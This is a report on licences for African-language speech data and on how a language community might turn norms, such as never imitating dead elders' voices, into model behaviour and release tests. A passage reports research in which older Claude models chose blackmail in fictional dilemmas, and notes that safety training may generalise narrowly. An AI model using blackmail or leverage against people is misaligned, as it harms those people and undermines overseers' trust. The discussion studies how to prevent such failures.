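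## What do the licences written for African languages require?

Te Hiku Media builds its own tools and approves their users one at a time. Researchers who collect African speech usually have less leverage, because they rely on outside funders and often have to publish their data for anyone to use. Two licences try to get them something in return. The first is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, whose Igbo name roughly means "community development". CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya that helped to develop the licence, says it was launched at an AI conference in Dakar in September 2024. Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, followed in 2025 with the Esethu licence, which borrows the idea but changes the terms.

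### The complaint about equal terms

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) explain the complaint with a story that has invented characters but draws on conversations with African data scientists and start-ups between 2019 and 2024. In the story, four researchers and their partners spend months producing labelled text in 20 African languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights in a work. A global technology company soon turns it into a translation product that local schools, start-ups and the contributors can't afford.

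When this happens, as Omino puts it in *The NOODL license*, African developers are "relegated to data collectors".

A licence that banned commercial use would have stopped the company, but it would also have stopped an African start-up. Okorie and Omino compare the choice to an Igbo proverb about a poor man's two knives, one blunt and the other missing its head. Some researchers have avoided the choice by not releasing their data. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team could not release them because there was no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who created them.

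Okorie and Omino take their main argument from a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. Copyright law required permission to adapt books for blind readers, and the court held that the law could not treat those readers as if they were in the same position as everyone else. Okorie and Omino think a Kenyan start-up and a global company that download the same dataset are not in the same position either.

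The comparison is imperfect because the court removed an obstacle for blind readers, whereas NOODL leaves African users in mostly the same position as an open licence would and adds an obligation for others. Local developers benefit from that obligation only if it brings them money, computers or work, or slows their competitors.

### How NOODL sorts its users

NOODL requires all users to credit the dataset's creators and to share any adapted version under NOODL or a compatible licence, a condition known as share-alike. The other terms depend on where the user is. Someone in a developing country, which NOODL defines as any country the World Bank does not class as high-income, can use the data for free. Someone in a high-income country must first provide whatever benefit the dataset's provider has asked for, which could be money, access to computers, or a share in the work of building the product.

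For example, a lecturer in Kisumu could download a NOODL dataset and start training a model immediately. A company in Munich would first have to contact the provider, who might ask for six months of computing time in return. Tarkowski sees this extra step as useful because it forces the company to deal with the people who made the data.

According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but regains it by correcting the breach within 30 days. The permission is irrevocable for developing-country users who comply, so a community can't later tighten the terms for them. Te Hiku Media hopes to be able to tighten the terms of its own "living" licences.

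Published accounts differ on whether a local company may sell what it builds with the data. According to Okorie and Omino, who wrote the licence, users from developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside Africa and other developing countries. CIPIT describes the same limit, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If Okorie and Omino are right, a start-up in Kisumu could sell a Dholuo dictation app to emigrants in London but not to its neighbours. That might keep products affordable for the people who supplied the data, but the start-up would lose most of its customers.

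It is also unclear who counts as a developing-country user. CIPIT defines the standard recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, while Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" one. A Kenyan student living in Toronto meets only the second definition. Citizenship is also a poor fit for companies, and an American firm could argue that its subsidiary in Nairobi qualifies.

### The Split Sheet and the Maseno workshops

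When a company gives a benefit, the data provider has to decide who receives it. The licence comes with an optional form, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, on which contributors record who did what and agree on each person's percentage at the start of a project. If a company pays $10,000 for a dataset and the sheet assigns half to the 50 speakers, 30 per cent to the transcribers and 20 per cent to the university, each speaker receives $100.

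Agreeing on percentages early should prevent some arguments, because nobody yet knows whether there will be any money. But the sheet lists people who worked on the dataset, not everyone who speaks the language. If a community wants its schools to receive part of the income, it has to give them a share too.

Maseno University in western Kenya was the first to put NOODL into practice with a community. Lilian Wanzare led the creation of a speech dataset in Dholuo, a language with up to five million speakers. In workshops, people involved in making the dataset helped design the rules for sharing it and chose NOODL. According to *DhoNam* (2025), the dataset's listing on the data-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, lawyers and researchers also taught community representatives about intellectual property and how licences differ.

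In October and November 2025, 59 Dholuo speakers read sentences into their smartphones, producing 51 hours of speech. They first had to confirm that they understood how the recordings would be used and under which licence. This is much better consent than a general release form signed twenty years before anyone considered using the recordings for AI. But a small group working on one project chose the licence, and that group could hardly represent all five million Dholuo speakers. None of the recorded speakers was 60 or older, whereas Te Hiku Media took its direction from elders.

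### Esethu's fee

Esethu allows anyone to use a dataset for research and other non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence, provided they give credit and share any adaptations under the same terms. Commercial users must request a separate licence and pay a fee. African entities are exempt from the fee, but they still have to request the licence because the terms state only that the licensor "may permit" commercial use.

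Rajab and colleagues found it hard to define an African company. They settled on a definition that covers any company that is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or that operates elsewhere but whose largest shareholding is African. A Nigerian-owned business in London would therefore qualify, and so could a foreign-owned company that moved its headquarters to Nairobi.

The commercial agreement behind the isiXhosa dataset requires the parties to spend all proceeds on producing more data in isiXhosa or, if they agree, another African language. Speakers therefore benefit through paid recording work and, eventually, better tools. A community could ask for a school library under NOODL, but Esethu's fees could not pay for one.

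| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| University in Kenya, for research | Free | Free |
| University in Germany, for research | Must provide a benefit first | Free |
| Company in Kenya | No benefit owed, but accounts differ on where it may sell | No fee, but needs a commercial licence |
| Company in Brazil | Same terms as the Kenyan company | Fee |
| Company in the United States | Must provide a benefit first | Fee |

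Combining the Dholuo and isiXhosa recordings in one public dataset would be a problem, because NOODL requires adapted versions to stay under NOODL or a compatible licence, while Esethu's research licence requires them to stay under its own non-commercial terms. Okorie and Omino accept that more licences mean more confusion, and they suggest guidance and tools for checking which ones are compatible.

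### Ten hours of isiXhosa

Lelapa tried out Esethu on isiXhosa, which has about eight million native speakers in South Africa but only about 61 hours of publicly available speech data. Working with Way With Words, a transcription company, it recruited four women and four men to read articles from a government magazine. The readers were paid and recorded 10 hours of speech on their own phones and laptops. When some switched to English for numbers, the team asked them to use the isiXhosa words, which many people now use less often.

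To check that the recordings were useful, the researchers fine-tuned MMS, an open speech recogniser for more than 1,000 languages. They trained a small add-on to the model on almost eight hours of speech from four of the readers, then tested it on 40 minutes from two others. The original model got 35.6 per cent of words wrong. The fine-tuned model got 31 per cent wrong after ten passes through the training data and 32.1 per cent after fifteen.

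Nearly one word in three was still wrong, but this makes the model look worse than it is. IsiXhosa words are often long and contain a lot of grammar, and a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Only about 5 per cent of characters were wrong. Because the test included only two people, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result is good enough evidence that the recordings can help train a model. The test did not measure whether the licence works.

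### Could fees turn 10 hours into 893?

Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours within twelve months. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1 per cent of the cost of making the original dataset and rises by 20 per cent each quarter, and that all of it pays for new recordings.

Suppose the first 10 hours cost $10,000, or $1,000 an hour. Revenue would be $100 a month in the first quarter, then $120, $144 and about $173 a month in the following quarters. The year's total of $1,610 would pay for 1.6 more hours, bringing the dataset to 11.6 hours.

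The other 881 hours have no obvious source of funding. Going from 10 hours to 893 at the original cost would take $883,000, almost 550 times the projected revenue, and the paper mentions no other income or fall in recording costs. The projection may be based on hundreds of customers, each paying 1 per cent a month, but the paper doesn't say so. Even if the 20 per cent were monthly growth in the dataset, the result would be 89 hours, a tenth of the paper's figure. The paper also describes the increase as about 50-fold, but 893 is 89 times 10.

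The number of speakers is more consistent. The projection ends with 700 speakers, who would produce 875 hours if each recorded as much as the original eight did on average. So the paper plausibly estimates how many people it would take, but doesn't show how to pay them. Reinvesting fees is still a reasonable rule, but a community should not count on it to build a large dataset unless a customer is willing to pay far more than this.

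### Is nationality the right test?

Some of the people consulted about NOODL thought it divided users in the wrong way. Researchers at Lelapa pointed out that developing countries also differ greatly in power, and argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world. Esethu does this for commercial users. Others suggested different terms for different sectors, such as health. Okorie and Omino agree that dividing users by sector may sometimes be better than dividing them by geography.

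Neither licence bases its terms on money and computing power, the advantage its supporters complain about. Omino, in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, contrasts a user from Brazil, who can use the data freely, with a "multi-million dollar tech company", which has to negotiate. But under NOODL, a multi-million-dollar company in Brazil also owes nothing, while a student in Portugal must provide a benefit in return. Esethu charges a small start-up in Bangladesh a fee but not a large bank in Johannesburg.

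A threshold based on annual revenue would fit the complaint better. But a university in Kisumu would then have to check a foreign company's accounts, whereas anyone can look up a country in the World Bank's list. This simplicity probably explains why an earlier Creative Commons licence, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, also defined a developing nation as one that the World Bank did not class as high-income.

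China is the most awkward case, because it has some of the world's largest AI companies but gets NOODL's lighter terms. Tarkowski would expect the licence to treat Chinese and American companies the same. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped*, China is still upper-middle-income. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) lists six countries that moved up an income class in July 2026, none of them into the high-income group. These classes apply until the end of June 2027.

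Chinese users may soon lose NOODL's lighter terms. Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks of the World’s Developed Countries* (2026) describes China as close to high-income status. If it reached that status in July 2027, the lighter terms would end, but CIPIT describes a five-year grace period before Chinese users could be liable for infringement. A company in Shenzhen could train on Dholuo speech today and have until 2032 to comply. Esethu avoids this delay by charging Chinese companies now.

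### Benefits without a price

NOODL leaves the provider to define the benefit. Tarkowski thinks the scheme needs more examples and guidance on how it would work in practice. The argument for leaving the benefit undefined is that communities want different things. A university may need computers, while a group of speakers may prefer jobs or a free app.

That flexibility makes sense, but a company can't budget for an unspecified benefit. It might instead choose a language whose data have a stated price, or scrape speech from the web. The provider also has to set the benefit before the company uses the data, when neither side knows what the data will earn. A flat fee of $5,000 would be easy to collect but would look very small if the product made millions. A provider could publish a default price and let a company propose something else of equal value.

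NOODL makes the benefit a condition of use, but the Dholuo listing on Mozilla Data Collective says that users from developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that help contributors. It suggests scholarships, translation software and support for local businesses, among other things, but sets no amount or deadline, so a company could reasonably conclude that the benefit is optional.

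Communities are expected to decide which benefits to ask for, but the licence's text does not require this. The legal power belongs to the "Dataset Provider", the individual or organisation that grants the licence, which could be a university department that never consults the language's speakers. Tarkowski says a licence cannot enforce community participation, although it can become a norm.

He is probably right about a licence on its own, since it binds the people who use the data and not the people the provider ought to consult. But before recording began, the university could promise in a separate contract not to set or waive a benefit without the approval of a committee elected by the speakers. Esethu needs something similar. Rajab and colleagues write that the native-speaking community keeps ownership, but the clauses they publish leave spending decisions to the parties to the commercial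 agreement and include no vote by speakers.

### Who has used them?

At least eight datasets on Mozilla Data Collective carried the NOODL licence by 7 April 2026, so Tarkowski's count of one was too low. A ninth has appeared on the platform, which hosts more than 470 datasets. The earliest dated release, Mozilla Data Collective's *Basaa-ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2025), came out on 1 December 2025, almost three weeks before the Dholuo recordings.

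Six of the nine datasets come from one organisation, the Institute of African Digital Humanities. Two cover Bulu, and there is one each for Basaa, Akoose, Mvele and Lingala. Most are small. For example, Mozilla Data Collective's *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026) has a little over three hours of speech, all from one man.

Some of these datasets carry NOODL's name but do not grant its usual permissions. The Bulu listing limits the data to research and forbids modification, redistribution and generative AI without the owner's permission. Mozilla Data Collective's *Mvele_ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2026) has the same restrictions. NOODL normally lets people in developing countries adapt and share the data, so a start-up in Cameroon gets far fewer rights to these datasets than it would expect. Tarkowski's count is easier to defend if it means datasets whose makers are known to have chosen NOODL through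 a community process, of which Maseno is still the only documented case.

Esethu has been used even less. The isiXhosa recordings are the only dataset that Rajab and colleagues released under it.

As of early December 2026, no public report describes anyone paying a fee or providing a benefit under either licence. The project paid the isiXhosa readers wages, not a share of licence fees. Meta and the Mozilla Foundation funded the research behind NOODL, but their funding was not payment for using a dataset. The closest thing to a fee appears in Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), a collection of English-language radio clips from northern Uganda. Its steward says any access fees only cover its costs.

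The lack of payments may partly reflect how new the licences are. The Mozilla Foundation is still testing tools that let people who upload data control how they exchange value with users. But the longer the lack of payments continues, the more the licences will look like a way to discourage foreign companies instead of a way to earn something from them. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that a provider may be unable to trace someone who downloads a public dataset and ignores the terms.

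### From the data to the model

Both licences leave a gap when someone trains a model on the data. Lelapa published its fine-tuned isiXhosa models for public use, so a company outside Africa can obtain a model trained on the recordings without requesting the recordings. Whether the company owes anything for commercial use depends on the terms attached to the model, and perhaps on whether a court would treat the model's weights as an adaptation of the data.

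It is also unclear whether NOODL's share-alike rule covers trained models. The rule applies to adapted material, which CIPIT defines as material derived from the original and modified in a way that requires the provider's permission. A corrected or translated version of the dataset would probably qualify, but a model's weights might not, especially if courts decide that training does not need the copyright owner's permission. A provider that wants the rule to cover trained models should say so in the agreement.

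The licences also contain little about how a model should behave. A company that gave Maseno 20 laptops could meet NOODL's benefit requirement and then build software for transcribing tapped phone calls. An African company could get a free commercial licence for the isiXhosa data and build the same kind of software. Neither the benefit nor the fee would protect the hypothetical community that wanted to prevent surveillance and the imitation of its dead elders.

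Some stewards have added their own rules. The Dholuo listing forbids users from identifying the speakers, cloning their voices or training models that imitate them. This rule is close to the community's rule about its elders, but it restricts the people training the model and does not cover how the finished model should respond to a request for someone's voice. The listing also includes speech synthesis among the intended uses, so a developer would have to create a voice that didn't sound like any of the 59 speakers.

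The Bulu dataset is also meant for building text-to-speech software, and its licence also forbids imitating the speaker. This ban is much harder to follow here, because a model trained only on one man's recordings will normally sound like him.

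## How do a community's values become rules for a model's behaviour?

Perry and colleagues found that creators had little say over models trained on their work. They divide what a creative community can govern into three layers. Storage covers where the files are and who can open them. Circulation covers the terms for sharing them, including credit, payment and withdrawal. Learning covers who may train a model on the files, and who then holds, adapts and passes on the model.

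The TRANSFER Data Trust, an artists' cooperative, has good control over how its members' work is stored and circulated. It formed when a gallery closed in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, and the members vote every quarter on how to run the trust. They can withdraw a work from the archive, but not from a model already trained on it. The 15 choirs in the Choral Data Trust were in much the same position once they had agreed to training.

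Te Hiku Media governs the learning layer because it employs the engineers. A community that relies on an outside developer has to give the developer instructions, and an engineer would have to guess much of what "never imitate a named dead person's voice" requires. The community can apply this norm through the choice of training data, the licence, the training and a test before release.

### Leaving voices out of the data

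Some artists steer models by choosing the training data. Anna Ridler photographed and labelled ten thousand tulips, then trained an image generator on the photographs. The music project Dadabots trains each model on a single album so that its output stays close to the album's sound. This works well when the model learns only from the chosen data.

Suppose 120 of the invented community's 200 hours of recordings come from elders who have died. The developer could use all 200 hours to teach the model to transcribe, because transcription produces only text. It could limit training for reading aloud to the 80 hours from living speakers, or to one speaker who has agreed to lend her voice, as Ngaringi Katipa did in Waikato. It should also remove speakers' names from the files so that the model cannot connect a name with a voice.

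If a community left recordings of dead elders out of the training data, a user who typed a dead elder's name would get nothing like his voice. But many recent speech generators can copy a voice from a short clip, and a model fine-tuned from one of these may keep that ability, so a granddaughter with an old cassette could supply the clip. Leaving out these recordings also wouldn't address elders who die after the model is trained. And the oldest recordings may contain the pronunciation that the community most wants its children to hear.

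Anthropic researchers have studied a way to confine certain risky knowledge to separate modules of a language model, which the developer can switch on or off. A speech model built this way could hold each elder's voice in its own module, and the steward could have that module switched off if the elder later died. Whether the method would work for voices is unknown.

### Writing the norm into a licence

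*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that AI licences should forbid particular uses. It suggested that people who create data could also write such clauses, based on their own view of how others should use it. These behavioural-use clauses restrict what users may do and don't set norms for the model itself.

Developers quickly adopted licences with behavioural use clauses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of licensed models using Responsible AI Licences, the best-known family with such clauses, rose from 1 per cent in September 2022 to 24 per cent (41,700 models) in January 2024.

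McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) repeated the count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* and found that the share of licensed models with clauses restricting use had fallen to 12.1 per cent. The number of models with such clauses had still roughly doubled to 79,000, because there were almost 650,000 licensed models by then. Much of the earlier growth came from a few famous models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the many models derived from them. Developers who build on one of these usually take over its licence, so the totals are a poor measure of how many people decided for themselves what to forbid.

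Writing a licence is hard without a lawyer. One AI researcher told McDuff and colleagues that it "would have required resources that we didn't have". Their website assembles a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and up to 15 optional ones, and people used it to make more than 300 licences in 14 months. A language committee could use it too, but none of the clauses cover elders or ancestors.

McDuff and colleagues found 22 kinds of restriction in seven licences. One comes close to the community's norm by forbidding users to synthesise a person's voice without that person's prior informed consent. But a dead elder cannot consent, and a court might read the clause as a permanent ban or decide that it protects only the living. If the elder once signed a broad release form, a user could argue that he had already consented. The clause also gives his family and community no part in the decision.

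The community would do better to write its own wording. It could forbid users from producing speech that listeners would take for the voice of someone who has died, unless the steward has agreed in writing after consulting the family. That would cover a recognisable voice even if the speaker isn't named. The ban on surveillance also needs its own wording, because the standard clauses concern the military and real-time identification in public places, and neither clearly covers a contractor who transcribes tapped phone calls.

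Even a well-written clause in a community's licence tends to get lost as software passes from one developer to the next. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains that ran from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model and then to an application on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many licences written for machine learning restrict use. When a dataset had a machine-learning licence, 55.8 per cent of the links to a model kept it, but when a model had one, only 4.2 per cent of the links to an application did.

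These figures describe labels, not the full legal text. An application's label may cover only the programmer's own code, so a missing label does not prove that anyone broke the terms or that the ban has lapsed. But without the label, people using the application probably never hear of the ban. A clause is more useful against a company that signed it, and Te Hiku Media requires users of its interface to sign one.

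### Asking people what the rules should be

To build a community's norm into a model, a developer needs more detail than a licence usually gives, and the community needs a way to agree on that detail. Two experiments in the United States tried different ways of getting rules for chatbots from the public.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense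 and off-topic statements, which left 275.

The software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other:

score = (share of group A that agreed) × (share of group B that agreed)

A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement supported by 99 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other would score about 0.40, even though it would win an ordinary vote if the groups were the same size. The researchers chose the cut-off only so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

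*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects a minority from rules it dislikes, provided the minority is large enough to show up as a group, but it gives much less help to a minority that wants a rule. Suppose all the invented community's older speakers and 65 per cent of the younger ones support the ban on dead voices, while the rest press "Pass". The ban scores 0.65 and fails, although nobody has voted against it. When a rule matters a great deal to a few families, the community could let them propose it and require a large majority to stop it.

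The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this kind of training, a model uses a principle to choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the chatbot towards the chosen answers. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

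The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. So different principles can change a model's behaviour in the expected direction. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed any particular principle, and *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated this. A family cannot learn much from an average bias score about whether the model will refuse to imitate a grandfather.

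The process also dropped some statements because they could not be put into practice through a constitution. One was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. "No surveillance" might have been dropped for the same reason, because a model's input rarely shows who is using it and why.

In *STELA*, Google DeepMind researchers (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) started from examples instead of statements. They recruited 44 people from four US groups (women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians), paid them $150 each, and held two 90-minute online discussions with each group. Before the discussions, specialists listed the kinds of abuse each group meets online, and the researchers used an AI model to generate conversations that were borderline but not plainly offensive. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, explained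 their ratings, and rated the answers again after discussing them.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that after five years in industry the engineer was no longer underprivileged. Participants said the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying. Similar complaints from three of the groups became a single rule that the chatbot should not assume anything users have not stated about themselves.

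The discussions produced 38 rules. The researchers classified about 11 per cent of them as being about avoiding harm, compared with 30 to 73 per cent in three sets of rules from AI developers. Around 21 per cent were about impartiality, which did not appear in the sets for Claude and Llama 2. The choice of conversations must have influenced these figures, but they suggest that developers who write the rules alone will miss things that users care about.

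This method suits a language community well because many people can immediately say that something sounds wrong but would struggle to write a rule about it. However, the researchers wrote the rules from their notes, and outside specialists checked them against what people had said. A community could easily fix this weakness by having the participants approve the wording. The study ended with a list of rules, so it gives no evidence about how a model trained on them would behave.

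### From one norm to a set of decisions

More recent work has tried to cover the whole process of turning a principle into something an engineer can check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into determining the norms, validating them, implementing them and verifying the result. The invented community could begin with discussions like those in STELA, using descriptions of possible requests instead of chatbot conversations. It might reach decisions like these.

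| Request | Possible decision | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read a story in the voice of a named dead elder | Refuse, and offer the standard voice | Examples of the request in many different wordings |
| Copy the voice on an uploaded clip, with no name given | Refuse if the speaker has died | Software that compares the clip with recordings of dead elders |
| Tell a story about a dead elder in the standard voice | Allow | Examples that stop the model from refusing whenever it sees his name |
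| Play an elder's original recording | Allow for people the family has approved | A link to the archive, with no generated speech |
| Read in the voice of a living elder who has agreed | Allow, and stop when she dies unless her chosen representative agrees | A list that the steward can update |
| Read in the voice of a grandson who sounds like his grandfather | Allow if the grandson agrees | A person who can overrule a false match |

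Without such a list, the developer would make most of these decisions without noticing.

If the model is a chat assistant that can speak, the developer can fine-tune it on examples of good answers, or on a principle such as "Choose the response that does not imitate someone who has died". Earlier research that *C3AI* summarises found that a few general principles can make an assistant fairly harmless, but that specific ones are better at steering its finer behaviour. A principle as general as "Respect our ancestors" would therefore be a poor one to train on.

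A plain text-to-speech model turns whatever text it receives into sound, so it can't apply a written principle or refuse a request. The community's norms have to go into separate software that checks requests and compares voices. The steward can update this software without retraining the model, even on the day of a funeral. But anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run the model without the software.

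Training can catch requests that a list of names would miss, such as "read it the way my great-grandfather used to". It will probably still miss some nicknames, and it cannot help when a user falsely says that the person is alive. It can also make the model refuse to mention the dead at all, even though the tool is meant to pass on their stories.

### Why the base model's habits remain

A small community will nearly always fine-tune somebody else's model, and most of that model's behaviour won't change. If none of the fine-tuning examples concern copying a voice from a clip, nothing in the training pushes the model to stop doing it.

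Developers also often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, as Lelapa did for isiXhosa. Suppose the base model has a billion weights, and the add-on has ten million, or 1 per cent as many, and is trained on 200 hours of speech. The base model may have learned from hundreds of thousands of hours. The add-on can greatly improve how the model handles the sounds of one language, but it probably would not replace everything the base model had learned about how to treat a request.

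The nearest direct evidence comes from chatbots. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why older versions of Anthropic's model Claude sometimes chose blackmail in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that the safety training had gaps, and hypothesised that in such gaps a model falls back on its initial general training, which included a lot of science fiction about badly behaved machines. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, as if part of its training applied only to the character called Claude.

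Fine-tuning can change the base model's behaviour, however. *SafeTune* (2026) presents tools for measuring how fine-tuning affects a model's safety and repairing any damage. The fine-tuned models released with the tools refuse fewer requests than the originals, so a community could lose refusals that it wanted to keep. If the base developer had trained the model not to clone voices without consent, fine-tuning it on 200 hours of innocent recordings might weaken that training.

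One alternative is to keep the community's values in a separate model. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a design called Modular Pluralism, in which small language models, each representing a community or a point of view, work alongside a large general one. Developers can add a new community's model without retraining the large one. The community could then own and revise its model, but whoever ran the combined system would still decide how much influence it had.

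### Iceland's partnership with OpenAI

If so much depends on the base model, a community might try to influence the company that makes it, as Iceland has done. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that it was working with the Icelandic government to improve the model's Icelandic. Miðeind, a language technology company in Reykjavik, organised about 40 volunteers, who judged and corrected the model's answers. The aim was to improve its grammar and knowledge of Icelandic culture, so that people would not have to switch to English to use AI.

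Fewer than 400,000 people live in Iceland, and no company in a country that small could have built GPT-4. The partnership let Icelandic speakers help train one of the best models of its time. In Perry and colleagues' terms, though, they took part in the learning layer without governing it. OpenAI kept the weights and decided how to use the corrections, and Iceland gained no power to stop a later version.

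In a partnership of this kind, the company could build the dead-voice norm into its own product, so that the refusal applied to every customer, including those who had never heard of the community. No licence can do that. But some customers elsewhere want to hear a dead parent's voice again, and the company might well side with them. A refusal limited to the voices of the community's own elders would be easier to agree on. Iceland had a government to approach the company, while a community of 5,000 would probably have to join with others before a large company took much notice.

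### Do trained-in values hold?

A model can learn to refuse the requests in its training examples and still comply when a request looks different. Studies of this problem have had mixed results.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the ones in which it had misbehaved, with the assistant behaving well each time. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In the most efficient training data, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful answers. This data worked as well as the near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, adding documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about well-behaved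 AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well with one trained on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The models differed on multiple-choice questions close to those documents. In realistic conversations and tasks, the difference mostly disappeared, and sometimes the model trained on bad behaviour did better. This does not directly contradict the Claude results, because OpenAI deliberately left out the usual safety training and used only fictional scenarios from one dataset, while Anthropic's documents also explained the values it wanted the model to have.

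Anthropic's own researchers have since been more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues had measured particular methods that worked, while Lindsey was giving an overall judgement seven months later. It is safer for a community to assume that training will work in situations like the training examples and may fail elsewhere.

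The community does have the advantage of a narrow norm. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train away ten specific faults, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt took about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Imitating the dead is more like one of these faults than like a general lack of good character. But all ten faults already had public tests, and the community would have to write its own.

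These results suggest that the training examples should give reasons, for instance that an elder's family decides who may speak in his voice, and not just refusals. The examples should also vary widely, because a model trained on requests about 20 elders might learn only those 20 names. It would be worth testing whether the model also refuses requests about ten other elders left out of the training, in the community's language as well as in English.

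### A test before release

Communities have begun to help write such tests. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test for healthcare chatbots. Community members supplied material for it and worked with specialists to decide what to assess and how to judge the answers. The language specialists at Te Hiku Media similarly built a test from radio interviews and held back a model that misspelled northern speech.

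Suppose testers check the dead-voice norm by asking the model to imitate 30 elders, in 20 different ways each, and it imitates no one in all 600 requests. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 600, or 0.5 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 such requests a year would produce about 50 imitations. This estimate assumes that real users ask in much the same ways as the testers. A few mistakes in a thousand would be excellent for captions, but one convincing imitation could upset a family badly.

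Someone has to hear a failure in this test to confirm it, and the best judges are relatives who knew the voice, the very people the norm is meant to protect. The testers could use voice-matching software first and ask a willing relative to listen only to the doubtful cases. They should also include permitted requests, such as telling a story about an elder in the standard voice, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass.

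The community should keep some test questions secret. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios close to a test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in their wider audits. A developer in a hurry could easily do the same, perhaps without meaning to.

A test gives the community authority only if the contract bars the developer from releasing the model until it passes. The steward could strengthen this by holding back the last 50 hours of recordings until the model passes, although the developer might decide it can manage without them. The contract should also require a new test whenever the developer changes the model. For example, a model that passed in March could start imitating the dead in June, after the developer fine-tuned it to read advertisements for another customer.

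## How can a community find out that its rules were broken?

A right to retest a model helps only with developers the community already knows about. A company that copied the recordings without asking won't send its model to the steward for testing, and an approved user who starts transcribing tapped phone calls is unlikely to report it.

The invented community has three kinds of breach to look for: someone may have taken the recordings, trained a model on them, or used a model in a way the community forbids. Evidence of one rarely proves another. A student who downloads all 200 hours may only want to listen to them. A company that never visited the archive's website may have trained on somebody else's copy. A developer that had permission to train a model could still sell it to a police contractor.

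### Signs that someone took the recordings

If the recordings are on the steward's own server, its log shows which network address fetched which files and when. Two hundred hours of speech cut into 30-second clips makes 24,000 files. A learner might play 40 of them in an evening, so a program that fetches all 24,000 overnight is easy to spot. The log won't show what the program was for, and it may not show who owns it. Some companies' crawlers identify themselves, but nothing forces a scraper to do so.

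The steward could also put a different inaudible mark in each approved user's copy. If the recordings later turned up on a public website, the mark would show whose copy had leaked.

Neither method helps with recordings the steward doesn't hold. If a family has put an elder's stories on YouTube, only YouTube can see who copies them. Collectors can also go directly to speakers. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that Michael Running Wolf, founder of the non-profit Indigenous in AI, said federally recognised American tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them. He added that some large datasets contain Indigenous data "with unexplained origins".

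### How Te Hiku Media found out about Whisper

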